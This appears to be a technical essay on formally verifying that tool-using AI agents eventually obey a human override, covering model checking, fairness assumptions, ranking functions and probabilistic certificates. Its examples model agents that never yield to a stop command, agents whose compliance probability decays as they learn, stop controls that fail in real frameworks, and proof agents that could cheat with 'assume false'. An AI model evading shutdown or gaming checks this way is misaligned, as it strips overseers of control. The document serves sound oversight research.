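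Without the fairness conditions, the four-state agent can reach a bad state in three moves. It goes from W to P, stores P, makes a tool call and returns to P. With the fairness conditions, the final state is no longer bad because the loop contains P but not S. Storing T and staying there does not produce a bad state either, because the loop never leaves T. Every other loop without compliance contains P, so an invariant checker can confirm that no bad state is reachable.

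Storing a state makes the model larger. With n states there can be n² + n combinations of current and stored state, not counting the extra bits. Even so, *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* reports that the method finds shortest looping counterexamples and that on selected examples it was exponentially faster than traditional checking with binary decision diagrams, which are compact representations of large sets of states.

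### Counting and blocking

Two newer algorithms, k-liveness and rlive, also use a safety checker but don't store a state. Both work on properties of the form FG q, "from some point on, q always holds". Any LTL problem can be put in this form by letting q mean "the automaton is not in a marked state". The automaton is unnecessary for the four-state agent, because an override stays pending until the agent stops for good, so eventual compliance amounts to FG ¬o.

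Koen Claessen and Niklas Sörensson published k-liveness in 2012. It relies on the fact that if FG q is true of a finite model, there is a number k such that q is false at most k times on any trace. The algorithm tries k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each attempt is a safety check.

In an obedient version of the agent, an override arrives during a tool call, the call returns at the next step, and the agent then yields. The only trace with an override therefore goes from W to T to P to S. The override is pending at two moments, so the checks for k = 0 and k = 1 fail and the check for k = 2 succeeds, which proves the property. For the original agent, no k works and the checks would continue forever, so another method has to find the counterexample.

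The algorithm rlive, published in 2024, searches for the counterexample by looking for a reachable state where q is false, then another reachable from that one, and so on. If it reaches one of these states again, it has found a lasso. If it can't find another, the safety checker returns a set of states, called a shoal, from which q can be false only finitely many times. The search avoids the shoal from then on.

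In the obedient agent, the search finds T, then P, and beyond P only S. The first shoal is {S}. P leads only into that shoal, so the search adds P next, then T for the same reason. No state with a pending override is left outside the shoals, which proves the property. In the original agent, the search goes from P to T and can then reach P again, which gives the lasso.

A yes from a model checker normally comes without evidence, so the user has to trust thousands of lines of code. Sindoni, Griggio and Tonetta, in *Certifying rlive*, show that the shoals contain enough information for an independent proof. Number them C₁ to Cₙ in the order of discovery. The proof rule then has three requirements:

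- A run that never enters a shoal never makes q false.
- A run inside C₁ ∪ … ∪ Cᵢ stays inside it.
- If q is false in a state of C₁ ∪ … ∪ Cᵢ, the next state is in C₁ ∪ … ∪ Cᵢ₋₁.

Each time q is false inside the shoals, the run moves down at least one level. There are finitely many levels, so q can be false only finitely often. The last two requirements concern single moves, and rlive supplies an invariant that reduces the first to single moves too, so an ordinary solver for propositional logic can check all the requirements.

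Sindoni and colleagues tested this on 53 hardware problems from past model-checking competitions. The theorem prover PVS certified 41 and ran out of memory on the other 12. The test set included only problems that the model checker nuXmv had already proved within 20 minutes, so the figures measure how often a proof can be certified, not how often rlive succeeds. PVS almost always took longer than the model checker and spent most of its time on logical bookkeeping. An earlier approach certified the result of the liveness-to-safety reduction, but its proof is about the changed model, so users still have to trust the reduction itself.

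The rlive certificates currently allow only one fairness condition. The agent's proof needs two, so an engineer would first have to combine them in a larger automaton.

### When a liveness proof implies a deadline

In a finite model without fairness assumptions, a guarantee of eventual compliance also limits how long compliance can take. If the model has n states and every trace satisfies G(o → F c), where o means an override and c means compliance, then compliance follows every override within n − 1 steps.

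To see why, suppose an override is pending and the agent takes n − 1 steps without complying. Counting the starting state, the run has passed through n states without c. At least one of the model's n states has c, since the property holds and an override can occur. So at most n − 1 states lack c, and the run must have visited one of them twice. The steps between the two visits form a loop without compliance. The agent can repeat this loop forever, and the resulting trace contradicts the assumption that the property holds.

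For such models, the dispute over whether "eventually" is too weak mostly disappears, because response, prompt response and bounded response with k = n − 1 are either all true or all false. The bound n − 1 may be too large to be useful in practice, since a trillion steps at a millisecond each take over 30 years. But once the property is proved, the exact worst case is easy to compute. The states that the agent can pass through between an override and compliance contain no cycle, so the worst case is the longest path through them, which is two steps for the obedient agent.

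The proof fails under fairness assumptions because the repeated loop may be unfair, in which case it isn't a counterexample. For example, the four-state agent satisfies the response property under its two fairness assumptions, but bounded response fails for every k. So if a finite-state check needed fairness to prove eventual compliance, there may be no deadline by which the system complies.

### A language model as an oracle

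A large language model is in principle a finite-state machine. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) proves this for any language model with a finite vocabulary and a finite context, the stretch of text that it processes at once. Each possible context is a state, and each new token moves the model to another state. With 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary and room for 100,000 tokens in the context, there are 10 to the power 500,000 possible contexts, which is too many to search.

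Researchers therefore represent only the software around the language model, such as tools, queues and approval steps, as a finite machine. They treat the language model as a nondeterministic oracle, so the machine has a branch for every option the language model could choose. This approximation is cautious because every trace of the real agent is also a trace of the machine, as long as the machine omits nothing the agent can do. A proof that the agent never sends money without approval then holds for any language model, including a malicious one.

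The same caution makes a proof of eventual deference fail. If the oracle can either yield or take another action that leads back to the same choice, the machine has a loop in which the oracle never yields, like the loop through P and T in the four-state agent, and the response property is false. To make it true, the engineer again has to assume strong fairness for *yield*, but whether the language model satisfies that assumption is the original question. The model checker can't help answer it, because the oracle contains no information about the language model.

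A given language model may well usually stop when asked, but the evidence for that has to come from training and tests. The finite-state proof adds only that the surrounding software doesn't prevent the model from stopping.

*AgentVerify* (2026), an independent researcher's preprint that hasn't been peer-reviewed, takes the oracle approach. It models an agent as a finite-state machine with about 120 states and provides 23 LTL templates for memory, tools, calls to outside services and contact with people. One template is a true liveness property, requiring that every request to a tool server gets a response. None of the templates requires the agent to obey an order to stop.

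The preprint presents its method as model checking, but its experiments check recorded runs. The agent runs until it finishes or hits a step limit, and the software then combines the recorded trace with a Büchi automaton. This can find a violation in that run, but it doesn't explore other choices the language model could have made. A finite trace also can't show that the liveness template is violated.

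The benchmark has 15 synthetic scenarios. Checking the recordings afterwards scored 86.67 per cent, against 80 per cent for simple conditions tested before and after each action. The difference is one scenario and isn't statistically significant (p = 0.43). AgentVerify's runtime monitor scored 6.67 per cent, because most violations took more steps than its deadlines allowed. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and rated 12, including this one, as having a high risk of bias. They also found no study that demonstrates model checking on realistic long tasks.

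The states in AgentVerify come from a hand-written mapping, which is a particular danger for liveness. Ultes-Nitsche and Wolper show why with their two servers, one of which can never unlock its resource again. If a model hides the lock and keeps only requests, results and rejections, both servers produce the same diagram, in which a result always remains possible. They give a condition under which simplification is safe for their check, and the faulty server's simplification does not meet that condition.

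### Stronger checks from 2026

Other work from 2026 does explore every branch, but mostly to check safety properties. In *TraceFix*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write coordination protocols for teams of agents, then checked the protocols with TLC, the model checker for Lamport's specification language TLA+. Each choice an agent makes is an either/or branch, and TLC tries both sides in every possible order of events. When TLC finds a fault, the language model gets the counterexample and repairs the protocol. All 48 protocols eventually passed, 30 of them on the first attempt. The largest had 7.7 million states, and no check took more than a minute.

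Xia and colleagues left out liveness checking because a correct protocol may contain a loop that never ends, for example when a reviewer keeps rejecting a draft, and not because of the models' size. Their specifications declare weak fairness, but none of the checks use it. The checks do cover deadlock, a state in which no agent can act, but this would not catch the four-state agent, which can always make another tool call.

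Their argument is convincing for termination but not for overrides. The response property allows the reviewer to reject drafts for years, as long as the team stops after someone orders it to. This property could be checked on the same protocols, and the result would depend on what performs the stop. If each agent's language model decides whether to stop, TLC would find a loop in which one agent never stops.

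*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) guarantees that every partial execution can be extended to a complete one. This has the same form as satisfaction within fairness, so it shows that finishing remains possible, not that it happens. It also doesn't show that an individual call to a language model ever returns. In *RECEIPT* (2026), two model checkers explored every ordering of steps in a protocol between an agent and the programs it starts. With the protocol's rules in place, none of its seven properties failed. An interruption also remained reachable, which again means only that it can happen. *Agentproof* (2026) checks workflow graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second, but only against policies in the safety fragment of LTL.

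Real liveness checks do appear in tools that make the language model commit to a plan first. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, have it write the plan as a short program, translate the program into a finite machine and check it in nuXmv before any tool runs. In one test, the agent handles a security alert, and one of the requirements is that every incident ticket it opens is eventually resolved or passed on:

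AG(ticket opened → AF(resolved ∨ escalated)).

The test used one safe plan and seven variants that the researchers had broken by hand, including one that leaves the ticket open and one that never isolates the infected machine. The checker caught all seven. A simplified version of the system that the checker extends, which judges each tool call separately, caught one. This comparison is less impressive because the researchers had chosen requirements that the earlier system could not check.

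Nikolaou and colleagues avoid the oracle problem because no language model determines whether the program continues once it is written. But their translation turns each loop into a free choice between another round and an exit, which they acknowledge can block safe plans. A loop over a finite list always ends, but in the finite-state model it can run forever, so the requirement AF done fails unless the model includes a fairness assumption. That assumption would be easy to defend because it concerns a Python loop, not a trained model.

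*Soteria* (2026) also checks plans before execution. For example, it can check that an agent that writes a file later reads it back. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool-use tasks, it had no violations with any of four language models, but it completed 9.3 to 18.6 per cent of the tasks. The best unguarded agent completed 30.2 per cent of the tasks, and 11.6 per cent without a violation.

These obligations belong to the task, but an override comes from outside it and can arrive at any point in the plan. A proof of deference therefore also has to cover the software that runs the plan. That software can enforce compliance instead of leaving it to the language model. If it blocks new tool calls once an override is pending, ends any running call after a fixed number of steps, and then stops the agent itself, the finite-state model has no loops in which the override stays pending. The response property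 then holds without fairness assumptions, and the longest path from override to stop gives the deadline for compliance.

The software may still not behave like the model. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) examined the approval, cancel and timeout controls in existing agent frameworks. Operators assume that no restricted action takes effect while a run is paused, cancelled or timed out. In small test programs that involved no language model, this assumption failed in several independently designed frameworks. A proof about a model whose stop command always works would not apply to these frameworks.

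## Ranking-function proofs for systems with unbounded state

Exhaustive checking works because a long enough run of a finite model must revisit a state. If a queue, a counter or a group of agents can grow without limit, a run can continue forever without repeating a state. Proofs for such systems normally use a ranking function, which assigns each state a value that falls as the system progresses but cannot fall forever.

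### A queue of unknown length

Suppose the example agent has promised to make certain tool calls and must finish them after an override before it stops, perhaps because they belong to a bank transfer. Let n be the number of calls still waiting, where n can be any natural number. The state now includes n, and the agent has three moves after an override:

- From (P, n) with n above zero, it starts a call and goes to (T, n − 1).
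- From (T, n), the call returns and the agent goes to (P, n).
- From (P, 0), it stops and goes to S.

With two calls waiting, the run is (P, 2), (T, 1), (P, 1), (T, 0), (P, 0), S. The agent clearly always stops, but a finite-state checker can't search infinitely many states. The usual solution is abstraction, which merges states until finitely many remain.

Suppose an engineer records only whether n is zero or positive. When the agent starts a call in (P, positive), the abstract state doesn't determine whether another call is left, so the next state may be (T, zero) or (T, positive). The agent returns from (T, positive) to (P, positive). The checker reports this loop as a counterexample, although no real run can follow it forever.

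A finer abstraction only moves the loop. If it distinguishes the numbers up to 99 and merges the rest, the loop appears at "100 or more". *Temporal Prophecy for Proving Temporal Properties of Infinite-State Systems* (Padon, Hoenicke and colleagues, 2021) points out that a system that always terminates may still have runs with more steps than any fixed finite abstraction has values, so some abstract value must repeat.

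The following ranking function settles the matter:

V(P, n) = 2n + 1, V(T, n) = 2n + 2, V(S) = 0.

Starting a call lowers V from 2n + 1 to 2(n − 1) + 2 = 2n. A call's return lowers it from 2n + 2 to 2n + 1, and stopping lowers it from 1 to 0. V decreases by one at every step, and a natural number can't decrease forever, so the agent reaches S.

V also equals the number of steps left. An override that arrives with n calls waiting takes 2n + 1 steps, so the operator can calculate the delay from the queue length on arrival. The response property therefore holds without any fairness assumption. But n can be arbitrarily large, so no single deadline covers every override. Bounded response fails for every k, and prompt response fails too. This combination is impossible in a finite model without fairness assumptions.

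An engineer can fix the two-valued abstraction by adding a Streett condition that if n falls infinitely often, it also rises infinitely often. The false loop violates this condition, so the checker would exclude it. However, the condition holds for the real agent only because a natural number can't fall forever, which is the same argument that a ranking function relies on.

### When tool calls add more calls

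Now suppose a tool call can add new calls to the queue when it returns, as when a search finds documents to open. If a call adds one, the agent goes from (T, n) to (P, n + 1) and V rises from 2n + 2 to 2n + 3, so the proof fails. No other ranking function would work either, because the response property is now false. An agent with one call waiting can start it, receive a new one when it returns, and continue like this forever.

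The simplest repair is to close the queue when the override arrives. Later calls wait until the human releases the agent, so the original ranking function V works again.

If some late calls are needed for a safe finish, the software can assign each call a level. A call may add any finite number of calls one level below its own, and a call at level 0 may add none. The rank is a list of the number of unfinished calls at each level, including the one that is running. Ranks are compared in lexicographic order, so the lower rank is the one with fewer calls at the highest level where the two differ. If a level-2 call returns and adds a million level-1 calls, the rank still falls, because there is one fewer call at level 2. With a fixed number of levels, the rank cannot fall forever. *Verifying First-Order Temporal Properties of Infinite-State Systems via Timers and Rankings* (2026) proves termination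 in this way for a program that repeatedly lowers one entry of an array and replaces the entry below it with an arbitrary number.

The language model can still choose which calls to add, because the proof relies only on the software that enforces the levels. But the operator can no longer calculate the delay from the queue. When the override arrives, the number of calls that a level-2 call will add may not yet be fixed, so the delay has no limit even for that one override. This may be acceptable for a background job, but it seems a poor guarantee for a stop button. A cap on how many calls each call may add would restore a limit that the operator can calculate.

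### A proof rule with fairness

So far, every tool call has returned at the next step. If a call can take any finite number of steps, the agent may stay in (T, n) for several steps without lowering V. The proof then needs weak fairness for *return* and a rule for which steps must lower V.

A rule from Lotan and Shoham (2024), in *Implicit Rankings for Verifying Liveness Properties in First-Order Logic*, extends easily to response properties. Let r be a condition that fairness makes true infinitely often. The prover has to find a rank V and a statement φ that describes the states with an unanswered override, such that:

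1. φ is true in every reachable state where o is true and c is not.
2. Every move from a state where φ is true leads either to compliance or to another state where φ is true.
3. No such move raises V unless it leads to compliance.
4. If r is true when the system makes the move, V falls unless the move leads to compliance.

Every trace on which r is true infinitely often then satisfies G(o → F c). If an override went unanswered, φ would stay true, V would never rise again, and each occurrence of r would lower V. Since r occurs infinitely often, V would fall infinitely often, which is impossible.

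Weak fairness for *return* fits this rule because it means that *return* is infinitely often either disabled or taken. Let r be "*return* is disabled, or the agent takes it now". In (P, n), *return* is disabled, so r is true, and V falls whether the agent starts a call or stops. In (T, n), waiting leaves V unchanged, which the rule allows because r is false. When the call returns, r is true and V falls. All four conditions hold, so even an agent with slow tools eventually stops.

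Strong fairness requires a more complex rule. For the original four-state agent, a rank would add nothing to the fairness assumption, because no quantity in that agent decreases between one opportunity to yield and the next. The obvious rank is 1 until the agent yields and 0 afterwards.

Finding φ and V is usually the hard part. No algorithm can find them for every program, because termination is undecidable, so tools either rely on a person to supply them or search with no guarantee of success.

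### Freezing part of the state

Another approach extends the search for loops to infinite models. For finite models, the liveness-to-safety reduction stores a state and checks whether it recurs. In an infinite model, a run that never complies may never repeat a state, so the absence of a repeated state doesn't prove that the system eventually complies. Padon and colleagues use dynamic abstraction, which compares only a finite part of the state, chosen during the run.

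Their models use first-order logic. A state consists of objects, such as threads and numbers, and relations between them, such as "thread x is waiting", so a single model can cover any number of threads. The method adds a monitor to the system:

- The monitor collects the objects that the run has referred to so far.
- At some moment, the freeze point, it fixes this finite set.
- From then on, it treats two states as equal if they agree about the objects in the set.
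- It raises an alarm if two later states are equal in this sense and the run has met the relevant fairness requirements both before the freeze point and between the two states.

The method is sound, meaning that if no alarm is reachable, no fair run violates the property. An ordinary safety proof can show that no alarm is reachable. Any fair run that did violate the property would eventually raise an alarm, because the frozen set is finite and the relations can hold among its objects in only finitely many ways. Some combination must therefore recur infinitely often while the run keeps meeting its fairness requirements, and this triggers the alarm.

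The first version of the queue passes this test. If the queue grew from zero one call at a time, the set frozen after the override contains every number from 0 to n. The monitor then detects each decrease in n, and no two states on the way to S look equal. In general, dynamic abstraction can succeed when the number of remaining steps has some finite bound at the freeze point, even if nobody knows the bound in advance.

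But the monitor can raise a false alarm. Padon and colleagues show this with the ticket protocol, an idealised version of a lock in the Linux kernel. Threads take numbered tickets and enter a critical section in that order. Each thread receives a finite number of tasks on entering and leaves when they are done. With fair scheduling, every waiting thread gets its turn. But when a thread takes its ticket, the threads ahead of it haven't received their tasks yet. If the monitor freezes its set at that moment, one of those threads may later work through a million tasks without any change visible to the monitor. Two different states then look equal, and the monitor raises an alarm. The same could happen with an agent that can stop only after other agents have emptied their queues.

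Temporal prophecy removes this false alarm by adding a variable that records whether a statement about the future is true. For the ticket protocol, the statement is "some thread eventually enters the critical section and stays there forever", and the proof considers both cases:

- If the statement is true, the monitor freezes its set only after that thread has entered for good. The thread's task number is then in the set, and every finished task makes a visible difference.
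- If the statement is false, every thread is outside the critical section infinitely often. This becomes an additional fairness requirement, so a loop must last long enough for the thread at the front to leave, which is also visible.

Because the system has no access to future states, two constraints define the variable for a statement G p. The first makes the variable true now exactly when p is true now and the variable is true at the next step. The second requires that, infinitely often, either the variable is true or p is false. Without the second constraint, the variable could stay false forever even though p is always true.

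Prophecy also lets the method combine proofs. If it can prove a property assuming some statement is true, and can also prove it assuming the statement is false, it can prove the property outright. The method is still incomplete, because for some systems the monitor can raise a false alarm about a true property whatever prophecy the user adds. Padon and colleagues report that no reduction from arbitrary first-order temporal properties to safety can avoid this.

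### Describing the decrease without the rank

Lotan and Shoham keep ranking functions but change how an SMT solver checks them. An SMT solver is a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, or proves that none exist. Many natural ranks are hard to check this way because they can't be written directly in first-order logic. For example, when an override is sent to a fleet of agents, the obvious rank is the number still running, but first-order logic can't directly count a set of unknown size.

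Lotan and Shoham's solution, which they call an implicit ranking, is to write a formula for the decrease and leave the rank itself unstated. For the fleet, the formula could be "no stopped agent has restarted, and at least one running agent has stopped". Whenever a step satisfies it, the number of running agents has fallen. The formula misses some decreases, such as a step in which two agents stop and one restarts. That can make a proof fail but can't make a false property pass. Lotan and Shoham also provide building blocks for combining simple implicit rankings into lexicographic orders and approximations of sums. The building blocks that aggregate over a whole set assume that the set is finite, though it can be any size.

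Their main examples are Dijkstra's self-stabilising protocols, in which a network can start in any state but eventually settles into having exactly one machine with a privilege. They verified the versions with k, four and three states per machine, and as far as they know, nobody had verified the last two with an SMT solver before. They also verified a leader-election protocol, mutual exclusion on a ring, and a binary counter that takes exponentially many steps to finish. Each check took less than ten minutes on a laptop, but people had to supply the rankings, and the three-state protocol also needed complicated hints for the solver.

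### Timers

Implicit rankings originally covered only response properties with fairness assumptions. *Timers and Rankings*, the January 2026 work with the array program, extends them to all first-order temporal properties. For each part of the negated property, it adds a timer whose value is the number of steps until that part is next true, or infinity if it never is. A positive finite timer falls by one at each step, and an infinite timer stays infinite.

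The infinite runs of the extended system are exactly the runs that violate the property, so the property holds if and only if the extended system always terminates. Unlike dynamic abstraction, this reduction is exact. It also needs no separate fairness assumptions, because it encodes them as timers that must keep reaching zero.

For the agent with slow tools, let u be the number of steps until *return* is next disabled or taken. The pair (V, u), compared lexicographically, falls at every step, because u falls while a call is running and V stays the same, and V falls when the call returns. The timer u exists only in the proof, so no one has to predict when a real tool will finish.

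The method proved all 17 examples in its evaluation, including Dijkstra's k-state protocol, and the slowest took 135 seconds. Six of them also had liveness-to-safety proofs in Ivy, the tool that Padon and colleagues extended, which allows a comparison of length in tokens:

| Example | Timers and rankings | Liveness-to-safety |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket protocol without task queues | 256 | 407 |
| Paxos, for agreement between servers | 238 | 521 |
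| Alternating bit protocol, for unreliable channels | 539 | 860 |
| Reliable broadcast, first property | 99 | 446 |
| Reliable broadcast, second property | 316 | 593 |
| Program for the Ackermann function | 211 | 748 |

The shorter proofs are probably easier to read and maintain, but length doesn't measure how hard they were to find. A person still had to invent each ranking and its supporting invariants.

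### Neural networks as ranking functions

Machine learning can take over the search for a rank. Giacobbe, Kroening and Parsert (2021), in *Neural Termination Analysis*, consider a loop that adds 1 to x as long as x < y or x < z. No linear expression in x, y and z is a valid rank for it, but this one is:

f(x, y, z) = max(y − x, 0) + max(z − x, 0).

This function is also a small neural network, with one neuron for each maximum. The method trains such networks on recorded runs, then uses an SMT solver to check every possible pass through the loop. The method found ranking functions for over 75 per cent of the programs in a standard benchmark.

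Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Model Checking*, extended the idea from termination to LTL properties of hardware. As in ordinary model checking, they combine the system with a Büchi automaton for the negated formula. The network assigns a number V to each combined state and has to meet two conditions:

- V never increases on any move.
- V strictly decreases on every move that leaves a marked state of the automaton (a "fair" state in their terminology).

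A violating run would visit marked states infinitely often and so lower V infinitely often, which is impossible. For the response property, the marked state is *waiting*, so V must fall at every step while the override is unanswered.

Training begins with random runs from random starting states. The program collects pairs of consecutive states and adjusts the network to reduce the penalty max(0, V(next) − V(current) + ε). Here ε is a small positive number if the current state is marked and zero otherwise. When the penalty is zero for every pair, the network meets both conditions on the sample.

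This isn't yet a proof, because the sample may have missed a move that breaks a condition. The program therefore rounds the network's weights to fixed-point numbers and uses an SMT solver to search for such a move from any state. If the solver finds one, the program adds it to the training data and resumes training. If the solver proves that none exists, the circuit satisfies the formula on every run.

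One example is a controller for a buffer that repeatedly fills up to seven packets and then empties. The buffer must be full infinitely often and empty infinitely often. In the automaton state for "never full again", the rank output by the network falls from 14 to 1 as the buffer empties and refills, counting down to the next time the buffer is full.

Giacobbe and colleagues compared their prototype with established model checkers on 194 tasks, with a limit of five hours for each:

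| Tool | Tasks completed | Average lead of the neural method |
|---|---|---|
| Neural model checking | 180 | – |
| Leading commercial tool | 156 | 11 points |
| nuXmv | 117 | 34 points |
| ABC | 57 | 60 points |

Giacobbe and colleagues report that the neural method completed 60 per cent more tasks than ABC, 34 per cent more than nuXmv and 11 per cent more than the commercial tool. These figures are differences in percentage points of the 194 tasks, averaged over all time limits up to five hours. Read as relative increases, they understate the difference from ABC, since with the full five hours the neural method completed more than three times as many tasks.

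The 194 tasks are variants of only ten designs, so the results may not carry over to other circuits. Training got stuck on one design, a display controller, and the neural method completed none of its ten tasks, while the commercial tool completed all of them. When training fails, the user learns nothing about whether the property is true.

In this work, the neural network serves as the proof, and the verified system is an ordinary circuit with no learned parts. The solver checks the trained network, so nobody has to trust the training. The networks are also tiny, with two hidden layers of eight and five neurons in the standard configuration. The results are therefore not evidence that a system controlled by a large neural network can be verified.

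The circuits have finitely many states too, and the two conditions would not work unchanged for the unbounded queue. The conditions never allow V to increase, but the queue can grow to any length before the override. V at the start would have to be at least as large as V after the override, no matter how many calls were waiting, and no natural number is large enough. The four-condition proof rule avoids this problem because it constrains V only while an override is unanswered.

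### Language models that write proofs

Language models can also write liveness proofs for a machine to check. In *TLA-Verus*, Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) translated TLA+ specifications from public GitHub repositories into the language of Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. They began with 16,459 pairs, each with a specification and a property to prove. One language-model agent writes the proof and runs Verus, and another reviews its work. The proof is accepted only if the reviewer approves it and automatic checks find no cheating.

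Strelbytska and colleagues' rule-based translator produced 5,160 usable tasks, and the agents proved 3,094 of them, or 60 per cent. They proved 304 of the 809 liveness properties, or 38 per cent, compared with 64 per cent of the other properties. Some tasks may be unproved because the property is false, not because the agents failed, but the researchers say their system can't reliably distinguish a false property from one that is merely hard to prove.

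A language model also did the translation, producing 12,352 usable tasks. The agents proved 492 of a sample of 500, but the sample contained only properties they had already proved in the other translation, so this 98 per cent is not a success rate on new problems.

In a separate test, eleven language models tried 40 tasks known to be provable. Opus-5 and GPT-5.6-sol-pro solved every task in at least one of three attempts, while gpt-oss-120b solved none. On the rule-based translations, the models together solved 58 of 110 attempted liveness tasks, compared with 73 to 76 for each of the other types. The liveness tasks were about as long as the safety tasks, so length doesn't explain the difference. A plausible reason is that liveness proofs need fairness and ranking arguments, which are rare in ordinary program verification.

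Even when Verus accepts a proof, we still have to trust several things besides Verus and its solver. One is that the agent proved the property rather than assuming it. Verus has commands that accept a statement without proof, and a single "assume false" makes everything provable. The automatic checks reject these commands and any change to the specification.

There is also no guarantee that either translator's Verus version means the same as the original. One translator at least applies fixed rules, but the other is a language model whose translation is judged by a second language model.

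The specification may be wrong. Strelbytska and colleagues describe a leader-election protocol in which no two servers should lead in the same term. The proving agent first claimed that this property was false and gave a ten-step counterexample. The reviewer noticed that the first step was impossible, and the agent then proved the property. But the property held because, with three or more servers, a mistake in the specification kept the protocol in its starting state, so it never elected a leader. This violates the specification's liveness property, which requires that there eventually be a leader, so a liveness property can expose a model that is stuck.

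These TLA+ proofs take the fairness assumptions in the specification as given, so the earlier doubts about assuming strong fairness for *yield* apply here too.

Strelbytska and colleagues' proofs cover specifications, not running software, and they leave connecting the two to future work. Verus can make that connection, and the earlier Anvil project used it to verify liveness for controllers that manage computer clusters.

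## Probabilistic certificates for systems that act at random

A ranking function has to keep decreasing on every run. If an agent decides at random whether to yield or make another tool call, no ranking function can do this, because the run W, P, T, P, T, … remains possible. The earlier proof excluded this run by assuming strong fairness for *yield*. A probabilistic model replaces that assumption with the probability that the agent yields when it is in P.

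### Eventual compliance with probability 1

Suppose the agent yields with the same probability p at every visit to P, whatever happened before, and every tool call returns at the next step. The chance that it still hasn't complied after k visits is (1 − p)^k, which tends to zero as k grows if p is above zero. The endless run is still a trace of the system, so the response property G(o → F c) does not hold on all traces. But the traces that violate it have a total probability of zero, so the property holds with probability 1, or "almost surely".

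This guarantee is weak when p is small. With p = 0.01, the agent has a 37 per cent chance of still running after 100 visits.

| p | Still running after 100 visits | Visits until the chance is below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.003% | 66 |
| 0.01 | 37% | 688 |
| 0.001 | 90% | 6,905 |

In a finite model with fixed probabilities, whether the property holds doesn't depend on the exact probabilities. If a path to S exists from every state with a pending override, then there are a number of steps n and a probability q above zero such that the agent reaches S within n steps with probability at least q, wherever it starts. After m stretches of n steps, the chance that it is still running is at most (1 − q)^m, which tends to zero as m grows. So AG EF c, which was too weak when the agent could choose freely, is enough here.

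That makes almost-sure compliance easy to obtain but of little use by itself. A language model usually picks each token at random and gives every token some positive probability, unless the sampler cuts off the unlikely ones. A finite model of such an agent could satisfy the property even if p is one in a billion. If the agent visits P once a second, the average wait is over 31 years.

### When the probability declines

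Now let the probability of yielding at visit k be 1/(k+1)². It is 1/4 at the first visit, 1/9 at the second and 1/16 at the third, and it never reaches zero. The chance that the agent is still running after k visits is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9) … (1 − 1/(k+1)²) = (k+2)/(2k+2).

The probability that the agent is still running falls from 3/4 after the first visit to 2/3 after the second and 5/8 after the third, and it approaches one half. The agent therefore has a one-half probability of never stopping, even though it could stop at any visit. If it has not stopped in the first ten visits, the chance that it ever will is only 1 in 12.

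The agent stops almost surely if the stopping probabilities add up to infinity, but it may run forever if their sum is finite and none of them is 1. If the probabilities decline more slowly, as 1/(k+1), their sum is infinite, so the agent stops almost surely. The chance that it is still running after k visits is also 1/(k+1), which tends to zero so slowly that the average number of visits is infinite.

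An agent that learns while it works can become less likely to comply with each update. Suppose each visit to P triggers an update, and the policy in force at visit k yields with probability 1/(k+1)². If an engineer froze any one of these policies, the agent would provably comply almost surely. If the agent keeps learning, it has a probability of 1/2 of never complying. A certificate for one policy doesn't apply to the next, and even certifying every policy separately doesn't guarantee that the learning agent will comply.

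Two repairs are straightforward. The engineer can prove a lower bound on p that holds for every future policy, which keeps the chance of non-compliance below (1 − p)^k with p set to that bound. Or the software can suspend learning while an override is pending, so that a single policy handles it. The second repair seems much easier to enforce, but each new policy still needs its own proof before the next override arrives.

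### Ranking supermartingales

In 2013 Aleksandar Chakarov and Sriram Sankaranarayanan adapted ranking functions to programs that make random choices. They used supermartingales, which are random quantities whose expected next value is never above their current one. A ranking supermartingale is a nonnegative function V on states whose expected next value is at least some fixed ε > 0 below its current value in every state before the goal. V may rise on individual moves, as long as it falls by at least ε on average.

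For the agent that yields with a fixed probability p, the following values work with ε = 1/2:

V(P) = 1/p, V(T) = 1/p + 1/2, V(S) = 0.

From T the agent returns to P, so V falls by exactly 1/2. From P it goes to S with probability p and to T otherwise, so the expected next value is

(1 − p)(1/p + 1/2) = 1/p − 1/2 − p/2,

which is lower than V(P) by a little over 1/2. With p = 0.01, V rises from 100 to 100.5 in 99 cases out of 100 and drops to 0 in the other one. The average is 99.495.

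The value 1/p is the average number of visits to P before the agent yields. The proof also shows that the agent takes at most 2/p steps on average before yielding, because V starts at 1/p, loses at least 1/2 per step on average while the agent runs, and can't go below zero.

The rule correctly rejects the declining agent. If an engineer gives each policy its own value of 1/p and counts only visits to P, V is 4 at the first visit and 9 at the second. The agent reaches the second visit with probability 3/4, so the expected next value is 6.75, up from 4. No other V would work, because the property is false.

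The agent that yields with probability 1/(k+1) has no ranking supermartingale either, even though it stops almost surely. A ranking supermartingale would guarantee a finite average delay, and this agent's average delay is infinite.

### Repeated overrides as a Streett pair

A ranking supermartingale covers only one override. Each time a human releases the agent and later interrupts it again, V has to go back up. *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) introduced a certificate that allows these increases and works for every omega-regular property.

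As in exhaustive checking, the first step is to combine the system with an automaton for the property. But the Büchi automaton used there chooses nondeterministically which override will go unanswered, and these choices have no probabilities, so the certificate needs a deterministic automaton. For the response property, this automaton needs only two states, *idle* and *waiting*. It moves to *waiting* when it reads o without c, and returns to *idle* when it reads c.

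The property then becomes a Streett condition on a pair of sets (A, B), where A contains the states in which the automaton is waiting and B those in which it is idle. A Streett supermartingale for the pair is a function V, never negative, with constants ε and M above zero such that:

- In A but outside B, the expected next value of V is lower by at least ε.
- In B, the expected next value may be higher, by at most M.
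- In all other states, the expected next value is no higher.

V can't fall below zero. On average, each visit to A lowers it by at least ε, and only visits to B can raise it. So if the system visits A infinitely often, it must also visit B infinitely often. Abate and colleagues use a convergence theorem by Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund to prove that this holds with probability 1.

In the agent's case, A contains P and T, and B contains W and S. The earlier values of V still work, with V(W) = 0, ε = 1/2 and M = 1/p. A request raises V from 0 to 1/p, which the second condition allows. The rise is at most 1/p however often the human sends overrides, so nobody has to estimate that frequency.

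Earlier proof rules could show that something happens infinitely often, or that something eventually holds for good, but only if that claim alone had probability 1. In an example from the 2024 work, a process tosses a coin, then either counts up through the positive numbers or runs through the odd negative ones. With probability 1, its value is even infinitely often or negative from some point on. Each alternative has probability one half, so the earlier rules can't prove either one. The function that is 1 on odd numbers and 0 on even ones certifies the combined claim.

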